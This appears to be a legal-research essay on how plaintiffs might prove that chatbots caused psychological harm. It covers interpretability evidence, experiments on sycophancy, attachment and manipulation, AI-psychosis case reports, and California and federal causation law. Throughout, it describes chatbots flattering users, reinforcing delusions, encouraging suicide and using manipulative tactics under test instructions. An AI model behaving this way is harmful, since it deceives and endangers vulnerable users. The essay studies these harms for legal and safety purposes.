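The expert could also compare versions of the model from before and after the company began training on users' approval. If the later version scored much higher for sycophancy on the same conversation, the company would find it harder to blame Robin's saved preferences. *The Assistant Axis* might help show that a safer design was feasible, because Lu and colleagues reduced harmful replies without degrading the models' abilities.

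Proving intent is much harder, because the legal question is what the company intended. Finding approval-seeking inside the model doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted it there. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that people's intentions shape every layer of an AI system, so courts should ask whose intentions, at which stage, did most to make the output possible. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using a system's training objective as evidence of purpose, its training data and risk logs as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of care. These are scholars' proposals, but courts can already consider such records when a claim depends on what a company knew.

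The most valuable interpretability evidence may therefore be what the company has already collected. If its engineers monitored a sycophancy vector and saw its score rise after an update, Robin's lawyers could argue that the company had a warning. The vector wouldn't need to be accurate enough to explain any single reply. Records showing that the engineers investigated and fixed the problem would help the company.

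Interpretability might be most useful in supporting another expert's work. The expert could use a probe to help choose which parts of Robin's messages to change in a replay test, and the replay results would be the evidence presented to the jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if experts in their field would reasonably do so. An AI engineer might be able to meet that standard when relying on a probe, but Robin's psychologist probably couldn't.

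### Whether a judge should admit it

In the best possible version of this evidence, Robin's experts have the exact model and the full log. Both sides have agreed on how to find the approval-seeking direction, and independent researchers have measured the method's error rate on long conversations with the same model. Suppressing the direction cuts the share of discouraging replies from 31 percent to 8 percent, while suppressing random directions leaves it near 31 percent. The company's own expert gets the same result. Few judges would have a good reason to keep that evidence from a jury, and under *Garner*, the lack of an earlier study reaching the same conclusion wouldn't be enough to exclude it in California.

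Nobody has yet produced evidence like that about harm to a real user. A company would argue that experts have never validated these methods on conversations lasting months, that several unrelated vectors can produce the same effect, and that removing a real cause may have no effect. Inferring from an activation that "the bot wanted to please Robin" could involve the kind of analytical gap that led to exclusion in *Joiner*. Judges can also exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and a list of a chatbot's unspoken words could easily mislead jurors into thinking the expert had read the chatbot's mind.

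No court appears to have admitted or excluded interpretability evidence about why a chatbot wrote something, although many rulings on evidence are unpublished. With the methods available at the end of 2026, the objections to admitting it are stronger than the arguments in favor. A judge might reasonably let an expert testify that changing a particular internal pattern made the bot discourage Robin less often, if the expert had compared that change with random ones. The judge should not let the expert say that the pattern was the bot's motive, or offer the bot's own explanation as proof.

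## Studies of whether chatbots can cause such harm

Robin's replay test can't show that discouraging replies lead people to stop taking their medication, so Robin needs an expert on general causation. In its ruling on experts in the social media cases, the Los Angeles County Superior Court explained that the product need only be one possible cause of the harm, and that the harm need only affect some part of the population. Robin's expert could therefore rely on evidence about people who were already lonely or distrustful of doctors, even if most users come to no harm.

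### What each kind of study can show

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to use one chatbot, another, or none. The groups should then be alike on average in every other way, so if a later difference is too large to be luck, the chatbot probably caused it.

Observational studies follow people who decided for themselves how much to use a chatbot. Researchers often express the results as a relative risk, which is how many times more common a harm is among exposed people than among comparable unexposed people. Making the two groups comparable is difficult. People may turn to chatbots because they are lonely, so heavy users could be lonelier than others even if chatbots had no effect.

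Case reports describe individual patients in detail but have no comparison group. They can still be strong evidence when the injury is otherwise almost unknown. In 1961, doctors' reports of babies born with severely shortened limbs exposed the dangers of thalidomide, a drug taken for morning sickness. Suicide and psychosis are much more common, so a few cases among chatbot users are much weaker evidence.

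### Four weeks with a chatbot

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of ordinary chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

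The differences between groups were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people assigned to personal conversations finished 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent on the chatbot on a five-point scale. People with the engaging voice were 0.11 points less dependent than those who used text. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have had another cause, such as the season.

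Plaintiffs will prefer another result from the same trial. People who talked with ChatGPT for longer each day finished lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is observational even though the trial was randomized. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup during the month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Use was also light, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum under 28 minutes, while the Raine complaint alleges 3.7 hours.

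*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the allegations about design, because the researchers varied the chatbot's personality. They used a steering vector to make five versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

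Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased sadness at parting by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, the feeling of being understood by 10.3, and reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, by 2.7. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

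This is good evidence that a design choice can foster attachment. It is less helpful on memory, which the California plaintiffs allege OpenAI used to foster dependency. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likable or helpful people found it. But four weeks of short chats contain much less personal detail than months of long ones.

Companies can cite studies that found benefits. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), on four out of seven days, people felt significantly less lonely after talking with a chatbot than a control group did. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a chatbot designed to support well-being, participants reported more resilience, though the effect on negative feelings was not significant. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a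 year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they couldn't be sure how the other 743 were doing.

### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal advice. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders thought they were wrong, then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the outsiders. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds.

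| Effect of the sycophantic version, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | –1.45 | –0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the effects, so a company would struggle to argue that sycophancy affects only unusually vulnerable people.

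This experiment is the most useful of these to Robin. It compares a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, as a design-defect claim requires, and it found changes in how people judged their own lives. But Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts and measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation. Robin's expert would have to explain why a chatbot that makes people less willing to apologize to a friend could also make them abandon medical treatment.

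### Persuasion and manipulation

Political persuasion experiments are much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 77,000 people and found that chatbots persuaded mainly by filling their replies with factual claims. Personalization had only small effects. A company could accept these results and still argue that they are irrelevant to manipulation, because giving people accurate facts is persuasion rather than manipulation.

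Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, involving 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, or read cards that argued for one side. The researchers told some copies of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave others a hidden goal but told them not to deceive anyone.

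In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had told it to use such tactics, and 8.8 percent did when they hadn't. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs at about the same rate, and both did so more often than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. As in Shen and colleagues' experiment, signs of manipulation in a transcript poorly predicted how much the conversation influenced the person.

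The model had the least effect on health decisions, the subject closest to Robin's case. When told to manipulate, it made people more likely to switch their preferred supplement. But neither version was significantly more effective than the cards at getting people to give up bonus money for a trial supply. The model's safety training on health may have made it less engaging, or the cards in that study may have been unusually persuasive.

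The stakes in all these studies were small. The supplements were fictitious, and Americans in the policy study could give up a bonus of at most $3. Akbulut and colleagues explain that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. For the same reason, no ethics board would approve a trial of whether a chatbot can talk patients out of necessary medication.

### Patients with delusions

Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm, but they can look for it in hospital records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had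 amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients. In three others, it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who used chatbots in harmless ways. Chatbots may be especially dangerous when psychosis is just beginning. But Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people at this stage are "hungry for answers." Their illness may lead them to use chatbots, which may then make it worse.

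Twenty-four of the cases appeared in the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that GPT-4o was sycophantic but say their study can't establish causation. More people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them. The search also covered about 23 months after the release but only 17 before it.

The true number could be higher, since the researchers could find a case only if the notes mentioned AI. On the other hand, John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a surge of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

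Individual case reports often include other possible causes:

- Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot heavily. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had slept little.
- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode itself to drugs.
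- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week.

Collecting more such cases doesn't solve the problem if researchers choose them for their outcome. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from 19 people who believed chatbots had harmed them, and excludes logs that showed no sign of delusions. Its data can show how a chatbot responds to a delusional user, but not whether it made delusions more likely. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reports at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, but urges caution because the accounts come from news stories. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review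 of how patients use language models, concludes that evidence of this kind can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

News coverage can blur the distinction between causing harm and being linked to it. The headline of Harrison Dupré (2026), *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the article describes a review of existing research that linked extensive use to severe outcomes.

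### Tragedies that would have happened anyway

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

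The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3 percent of people worldwide, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate of 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, but the two rates can't be used to confirm each other, because the first is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of users in one week.

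Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, about 72,000 would die this way each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Some would leave transcripts in which they had confided in the chatbot. A series of suicides after chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that chatbots increase the risk.

But coincidental deaths could also hide real harm. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1 percent, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, which would be very hard to detect among the other 72,000. And even when coincidence explains a user's death, it doesn't explain any encouragement from the chatbot that appears in the transcript.

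Trials are much too small to settle whether chatbots can cause serious harm such as suicide. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a four-week trial with 981 people has less than a 1 percent chance of including even one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate, researchers would need to follow about 470,000 people for a year, half of them not using the chatbot. A small trial in which nobody came to serious harm would not prove that the product was safe either. If none of 981 people suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330.

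### The companies' own experiments

Chatbot companies can run large enough studies. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its product, then compares what they do. OpenAI ran a small A/B test before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Companies normally use these tests to see which version people prefer, but the same data could show which version does more harm.

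Suppose a company tested a more agreeable model on a million users and kept another million on the old one. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 1,500 users of the old model would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the new model raised that rate by 10 percent, about 1,650 of its users would. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tests. In Robin's case, the experts could count how many users in each group later told the chatbot they had stopped taking a prescribed drug.

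A company's own randomized test comparing two designs of its chatbot in ordinary use could be the strongest evidence of general causation that either side is likely to get. The company couldn't easily dismiss the test as junk science invented for a lawsuit, and a result showing no difference between the designs would be excellent evidence for the defense.

Such a test would still have weaknesses. A warmer chatbot might lead more people to confide suicidal thoughts they already had, which would increase the number of recorded cases even if the danger stayed the same. A user who dies or is hospitalized may look in the data like someone who lost interest in the app. Many tests are also too short to detect harm that builds up over months.

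No company appears to have published an A/B test that measured psychological harm. Kirk and colleagues' trials are the closest public substitute. Robin's lawyers should ask in discovery for the raw results of past tests as well as the reports, because the company may have recorded the relevant conversations without checking them for harm.

### From association to cause

When no single study settles whether an association is causal, experts often weigh the evidence using nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. The considerations don't produce a score, and there is no minimum number to satisfy.

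One of them is plausibility, meaning that there is a believable way for the exposure to cause the harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities and patterns of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to encourage delusional ideas. They call this mechanism provisional. The evidence on the others is uneven:

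| Consideration | Evidence that chatbots cause serious psychological harm |
|---|---|
| Strength of the association | No reliable relative risk for suicide or psychosis |
| Consistency across studies | Case reports describe similar patterns, but studies of loneliness disagree |
| Specificity (one exposure, one harm) | Weak, since suicide and psychosis have many causes |
| Temporality (exposure comes first) | Logs give exact dates, but early symptoms may predate the chats |
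| Gradient (more exposure, more harm) | Heavier users did worse in the MIT trial but chose how much to use it; in Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth |
| Plausibility | Good, given the experiments on sycophancy |
| Coherence with other knowledge | Uncertain, since Torous has not seen the expected surge |
| Experiment | Good for attachment and judgment, but lacking for serious harm |
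| Analogy | People can reinforce one another's delusions or encourage self-harm |

An expert could truthfully testify from this evidence that a sycophantic chatbot can distort users' judgment and probably can worsen delusions in some people who are already becoming ill. The evidence falls well short of showing that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people or increase the suicide rate.

### Ten of eleven experts

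In the social media litigation, the plaintiffs' experts also had to draw conclusions about young people's mental health from imperfect studies. Meta, Snap, Google and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, asked the Los Angeles court to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed ten of them to testify, as Bronstad (2025) reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*.

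Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the plaintiffs had to blame features such as endless scrolling and notifications. The companies argued that the experts had mixed up content and design, and that no expert could separate the harm done by those features from the harm done by the posts. Kuhl answered that the plaintiffs needed to show only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, not that the posts were harmless, and that juries often have to separate one cause from another.

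She also reasoned that if studies find harm regardless of what young people are viewing, the features are probably responsible. This argument is weaker, because a study that doesn't record what its participants saw can't rule out that the posts caused the harm.

The companies also accused the experts of "cherry-picking" studies. Gary Goldfield had reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and applied Bradford Hill's considerations. His review left out one of his own studies and a National Academies report that had found too little evidence that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The plaintiffs explained that he left out his own study because it was not a meta-analysis, and he testified that he had read the report and disagreed with it. Kuhl decided that an expert doesn't have to include every conflicting opinion.

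Kuhl also tolerated Goldfield's decision to group many mental harms and several platforms together. In lawsuits over the painkiller acetaminophen, a federal court had criticized an expert for combining autism, ADHD and other disorders in one analysis. Kuhl distinguished that case partly because its plaintiffs alleged only two disorders, while the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of harms.

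The ruling relied heavily on *Garner*, the diesel exhaust case, in which the appeals court treated inferring causation from association as a matter of informed scientific judgment. An expert could make that inference from inconclusive data, even though an international cancer agency had not. The companies preferred *Onglyza*, in which the expert on a diabetes drug had relied on one trial and misapplied six of Bradford Hill's nine considerations. Kuhl thought the social media experts were different because they had considered a whole body of research. One of them, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, acknowledged that no single study measuring use and health at the same time could prove causation, but argued that many such studies together could support it.

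The expert Kuhl excluded was a Danish clinical psychologist who treated adolescents. According to Bronstad, Kuhl wrote that the psychologist had not provided a methodology or done research, and that her opinion went "beyond the expertise required to diagnose an individual patient." Robin's psychologist could be excluded from testifying on general causation for the same reason. Mekelburg (2025) reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that Kuhl also barred all the experts from discussing the companies' intent.

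### The federal rulings

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, also admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony on general causation. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarizes an article in which three of the firm's lawyers argue that she misapplied Rule 702. They say she left questions about reliability to the jury, which the rule's 2023 amendment was supposed to prevent. Their advice is for defense lawyers, but they can point to other recent federal rulings that excluded experts after closer scrutiny.

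Gonzalez Rogers also limited the defense on 30 March 2026, when she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts before the trial of a Kentucky school district's lawsuit. As a result, the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). A chatbot company's expert could have testimony excluded in a similar way for treating a lack of proof of harm as proof of safety.

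The school district's case settled in May, so no jury weighed that evidence. Law360's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* notes that juries in other cases had by then returned verdicts against Meta and Google. Disputes over experts continued, and the docket of the Northern District of California lists a motion by Meta to exclude two experts and one by state attorneys general to exclude another. In July, the judge refused to exclude the states' damages expert, Law360 reports.

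### How far the comparison holds

*Garner* binds the San Francisco court handling the ChatGPT cases, but neither trial judge's ruling does. The chatbot plaintiffs have less research to offer. Goldfield could review five years of meta-analyses, while chatbot researchers have a few trials lasting weeks, conflicting observational studies and a small number of patients. Suicide and psychosis are too rare to measure in ordinary surveys, unlike depression and anxiety. An expert who relied on Cheng and colleagues' paper alone to explain a death would be in much the same position as the expert in *Onglyza*.

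Chatbot plaintiffs may be better off than social media plaintiffs on the issue of content and design. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, not from other users, so Section 230 is a less natural defense. Plaintiffs must still connect the replies to a defect, as the *Garcia* ruling requires, but an experiment that changes only a model's sycophancy makes that connection more directly than most social media research could.

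Kuhl was willing to group platforms together, but this may be harder to do with chatbots, because even versions of one model can differ so much. The MIT trial used GPT-4o, which helps plaintiffs who blame that model, but OpenAI could argue that the plaintiffs had used a different version.

Robin's expert would have the best chance of getting an opinion admitted by claiming only that months of sycophantic replies can strengthen a patient's distrust of a doctor and contribute to a decision to stop treatment. The expert could combine Cheng and colleagues' results on judgment with Kirk and colleagues' results on reliance, explain why Akbulut and colleagues found so little effect on health choices, and use older research on why patients abandon medication. A California judge could admit that opinion under *Garner*, but a federal judge might find the analytical gap between the research and the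 opinion too wide.

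## Proving what caused one person's harm

Suppose a judge lets Robin's expert testify that months of sycophantic replies can lead patients to abandon treatment. The company could accept that testimony and still argue that Robin, who hated the side effects, would have stopped taking the pills anyway. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims against OpenAI to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

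### But-for cause and substantial factor

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. To identify one, jurors imagine the same events without the defendant's wrongdoing. In Robin's case, they would usually imagine four months with a carefully designed bot rather than with no bot, because the alleged wrong is the bot's defect.

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough alone. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, so neither fire is a but-for cause. If the bot and an online forum had each been enough to make Robin give up the pills, their operators could blame each other in the same way.

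California juries ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which means a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The state's supreme court chose this wording in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), after a 12-year-old who couldn't swim drowned on an outing with a friend's family. The jury had found the friend's parents negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause." The court thought that phrase might have led jurors to look for the last event before the death.

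The substantial-factor test still includes the but-for test, since California's standard instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Much then depends on what counts as the same harm. If, without that conduct, Robin would have stopped the pills a year later or tapered off them under a doctor's supervision, then Robin would not have suffered this hospitalization.

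### When the user's own act comes last

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a deliberate act that relieved earlier wrongdoers of responsibility. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which take charge of people they know to be at risk, and for defendants who had caused a mental state in which the victim could not resist the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intends to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim could have resisted the impulse.

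Under *Tate*, families who allege only negligence may have to prove an irresistible impulse. But many courts now put more weight on foreseeability and ask whether the death was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. A family that accuses a company of releasing a bot likely to encourage suicidal users has a good argument that it was. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning would also make it hard to call such deaths unforeseeable. However, the company published that estimate six months after Adam Raine died, so his family needs earlier evidence of what the company knew.

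Companies can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal 24-year-old had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. Like the pastors, a chatbot is not a therapist. *Nally* helps much more against a claim that the chatbot failed to intervene than against a claim that it encouraged the suicide.

When a user attacks someone else, the company has to prove that the attack was a superseding cause. Under California's standard instruction, it must show that the attack was a highly unusual response, that it had no reason to expect such an act, and that the harm was a different kind from what the company's own conduct might have been expected to cause.

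The California case *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) suggests how judges might treat words that lead to physical harm. A radio station offered prizes to the first listeners who reached a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's supreme court upheld the station's liability because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of its broadcasts.

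In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. An appeals court rejected their claim, partly because Osbourne had recorded the music years earlier, with no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners." A chatbot interacts with a particular user in real time, so on this point the chatbot plaintiffs resemble the driver's family in *Weirum* more than the parents in *McCollum*.

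Robin's decision to stop taking medication is less likely to break the chain of causation than a suicide or a killing, because it is highly foreseeable that a patient will stop when a trusted adviser recommends it. A jury could still find Robin partly at fault for ignoring the doctor. California reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of fault, so if jurors put Robin's share at 40 percent, a $1 million award would become $600,000.

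The company can't avoid liability by arguing that a less vulnerable person would have ignored the bot. Under the "eggshell" rule, a defendant owes damages for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered none. But the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant caused the injury, and a defendant who worsens an existing condition owes damages only for the worsening. Robin's loneliness is therefore no defense, though the company might have one if evidence shows that Robin was already skipping doses before opening an account.

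### *Commonwealth v. Carter*

In the best-known American case about words causing a suicide, 17-year-old Michelle Carter spent days urging 18-year-old Conrad Roy in text messages to kill himself. Roy died in Massachusetts in July 2014. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped, and Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to go back.

In 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court affirmed the conviction in 2019. The judge reasoned that Roy broke the chain of causation from the text messages when he stopped his suicide attempt, and that Carter then caused his death by telling him to resume and neither calling for help nor telling him to stop.

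In Commonwealth v. Carter, the prosecution had to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, so the case is good authority that one person's words can legally cause another's suicide. Carter was convicted even though Roy had attempted suicide before. The court also rejected her lawyers' argument that the First Amendment protected what she had said.

The ruling also gives plaintiffs reason not to rely on the volume of a conversation alone. The court gave less weight to days of encouragement than to a single instruction given when Roy had changed his mind. Robin's lawyers should look for a similar moment in the log, such as an evening when Robin planned to call the doctor in the morning and the bot argued against it.

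Evidence of what was said may be better in a chatbot case than it was in Carter's prosecution. No recording of Carter's phone call existed. The main evidence of her instruction was a message she sent a friend two months later, supported by phone records showing that the calls took place. A chatbot log would contain the exact words and the time.

Other parts of *Carter* apply poorly to chatbots. The court could ask what Carter knew and wanted, and it could blame her for not phoning Roy's family. A chatbot can contact someone only if the company has built it to do so.

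### How clinicians identify a cause

To connect an exposure with one patient's illness, doctors who testify in injury cases usually rely on differential etiology, which lawyers often call differential diagnosis. The doctor lists the possible causes of the condition, then rules out candidates using the patient's history, records and tests. A cause can go on the list only if it can produce the condition, so this method depends on evidence of general causation.

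For Robin, the list might include the bot's advice, the side effects, a relapse of the illness that impaired Robin's judgment, the cost of the drug, advice from friends or websites, and ordinary forgetfulness. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of patients with chronic diseases in developed countries follow their treatment as prescribed, so the company can point out that people stopped taking their medication long before chatbots existed.

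Judges accept the method in principle but exclude experts who apply it carelessly. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, an oncologist blamed a weedkiller for the plaintiff's leukemia and ruled out obesity as a cause. According to Duane Morris, the trial court decided that he had not reliably ruled out obesity and excluded his opinion. His opinion was the only evidence of causation, so Monsanto won without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the exclusion.

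A New Jersey federal court was harsher in litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan. *New Jersey District Court Excludes Unreliable Plaintiff Expert Testimony* (2026) quotes the court calling an expert's reasoning "speculative, result-oriented, and unscientific." The patient had cirrhosis, the most potent risk factor for his kind of liver cancer, but the expert had called his cirrhosis mild and the risk it added very minor. Alexander (2025), writing for a blog aimed at defense lawyers, notes that the expert admitted some steps in her analysis were "pure speculation." Robin's psychologist would invite the same criticism by calling the side effects mild when the log is full of complaints about them.

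An expert witness who is too cautious can also lose a case. Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Tackles Insufficient Expert Testimony in Litigation* describes a woman who blamed Johnson & Johnson's shampoo and conditioner for her hair loss. She called a dermatologist who could neither "rule it in" nor "rule it out" as the cause. Testimony that a product might have caused harm does not meet a standard of more likely than not.

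California's state courts are somewhat more forgiving. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a trial judge threw out a verdict for a man who blamed a diabetes drug for his bladder cancer, partly because his expert had not excluded every other cause. The appeals court restored the verdict, holding that an expert need not rule out causes that are merely conceivable. Under that rule, Robin's expert would not have to investigate every imaginable reason for stopping, but would still have to address the side effects, because they are much more than a conceivable cause.

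Most evidence on how well doctors make such judgments comes from studies of drug reactions. Claudio Naranjo and colleagues (1981), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge whether drugs had caused the symptoms in 63 cases. Using only the usual categories, such as "probable" and "possible," pairs of raters agreed in 38 to 63 percent of cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.40. With a scored questionnaire, agreement rose to between 83 and 92 percent. Its questions included whether the symptoms improved when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient took it again.

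A similar questionnaire for chatbots would be easy to write and would make experts more consistent, but showing that its answers were right would be much harder. Nobody knows what caused most of these outcomes, so experts could not give a court an error rate.

### Reconstructing a dead person's state of mind

When the user has died, a psychologist may carry out a psychological autopsy, using records and interviews with relatives, friends and doctors to reconstruct the person's state of mind. Clinicians in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. A family suing a chatbot company usually already knows that the death was a suicide and wants the expert to explain why it happened.

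In *Psychological Autopsy Studies of Suicide* (2003), Jonathan Cavanagh and colleagues reviewed 76 studies that used this method. In the studies with a comparison group, a median of 90 percent of the people who died by suicide had a mental disorder, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group. If those figures are right, a company will nearly always find another possible cause in the records.

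But diagnoses made after someone has died may be unreliable. Heidi Hjelmeland and colleagues (2012) argue that relatives can't accurately answer many of the questions an interviewer must ask to make them. Relatives also know how the person died and are looking for an explanation. In a lawsuit, they may have money at stake as well.

The worst known failure followed a 1989 explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The Navy accused one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, of causing it deliberately. It relied partly on an FBI analysis of his personality, which was based on material that Navy investigators had supplied. The American Psychological Association assembled experts to review the analysis for Congress, and most of them rejected the FBI's certainty. Engineers later showed that the explosion could have been an accident, and in 1991 the Navy apologized to Hartwig's family.

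Some courts have nevertheless admitted this kind of evidence. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court approved a psychiatrist's testimony that a mother's abuse had contributed substantially to her 17-year-old daughter's suicide, although he had never met the daughter.

Chatbot logs could improve psychological autopsies, because a user may have written daily about thoughts they never shared with relatives. But the logs could also mislead the expert, because a person may tell a bot things to keep the conversation going, and a sycophantic bot may have helped shape the despair that the expert later treats as the cause of the death or as background to it. The expert should compare the log with messages to other people, school or work records, and anything the person wrote before using the bot.

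### Facts that count

Whether or not the user is alive, the same kinds of facts help to separate the bot's influence from everything else in the person's life:

| Fact | What would implicate the bot | What would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Robin first talks of stopping after weeks of the bot criticizing the doctor | Pharmacy records show late refills before Robin opened an account |
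| Intensity of use | Robin chatted for hours a day just before stopping | Robin had hardly used the app that month |
| Stated reasons | Robin told a sister that the bot had said it was safe | Robin told a friend that the nausea was unbearable |
| Change after an update or a break | Robin's trust in the doctor recovered during a two-week break and then fell again | Robin's attitude stayed the same throughout |
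| Wording | Robin began repeating a phrase that the bot had used first | Robin used the phrase first and the bot copied it |
| Other people | Everyone else urged Robin to keep taking the pills | An online forum was urging Robin to stop |

A change after a break or an update is probably the most valuable of these, because it comes closest to an experiment. If Robin's distrust of the doctor rose soon after the company released a more flattering model and fell after the company withdrew it, few other explanations would fit both dates. A single change is weaker evidence, since people often take a break from an app because something else in their life has changed.

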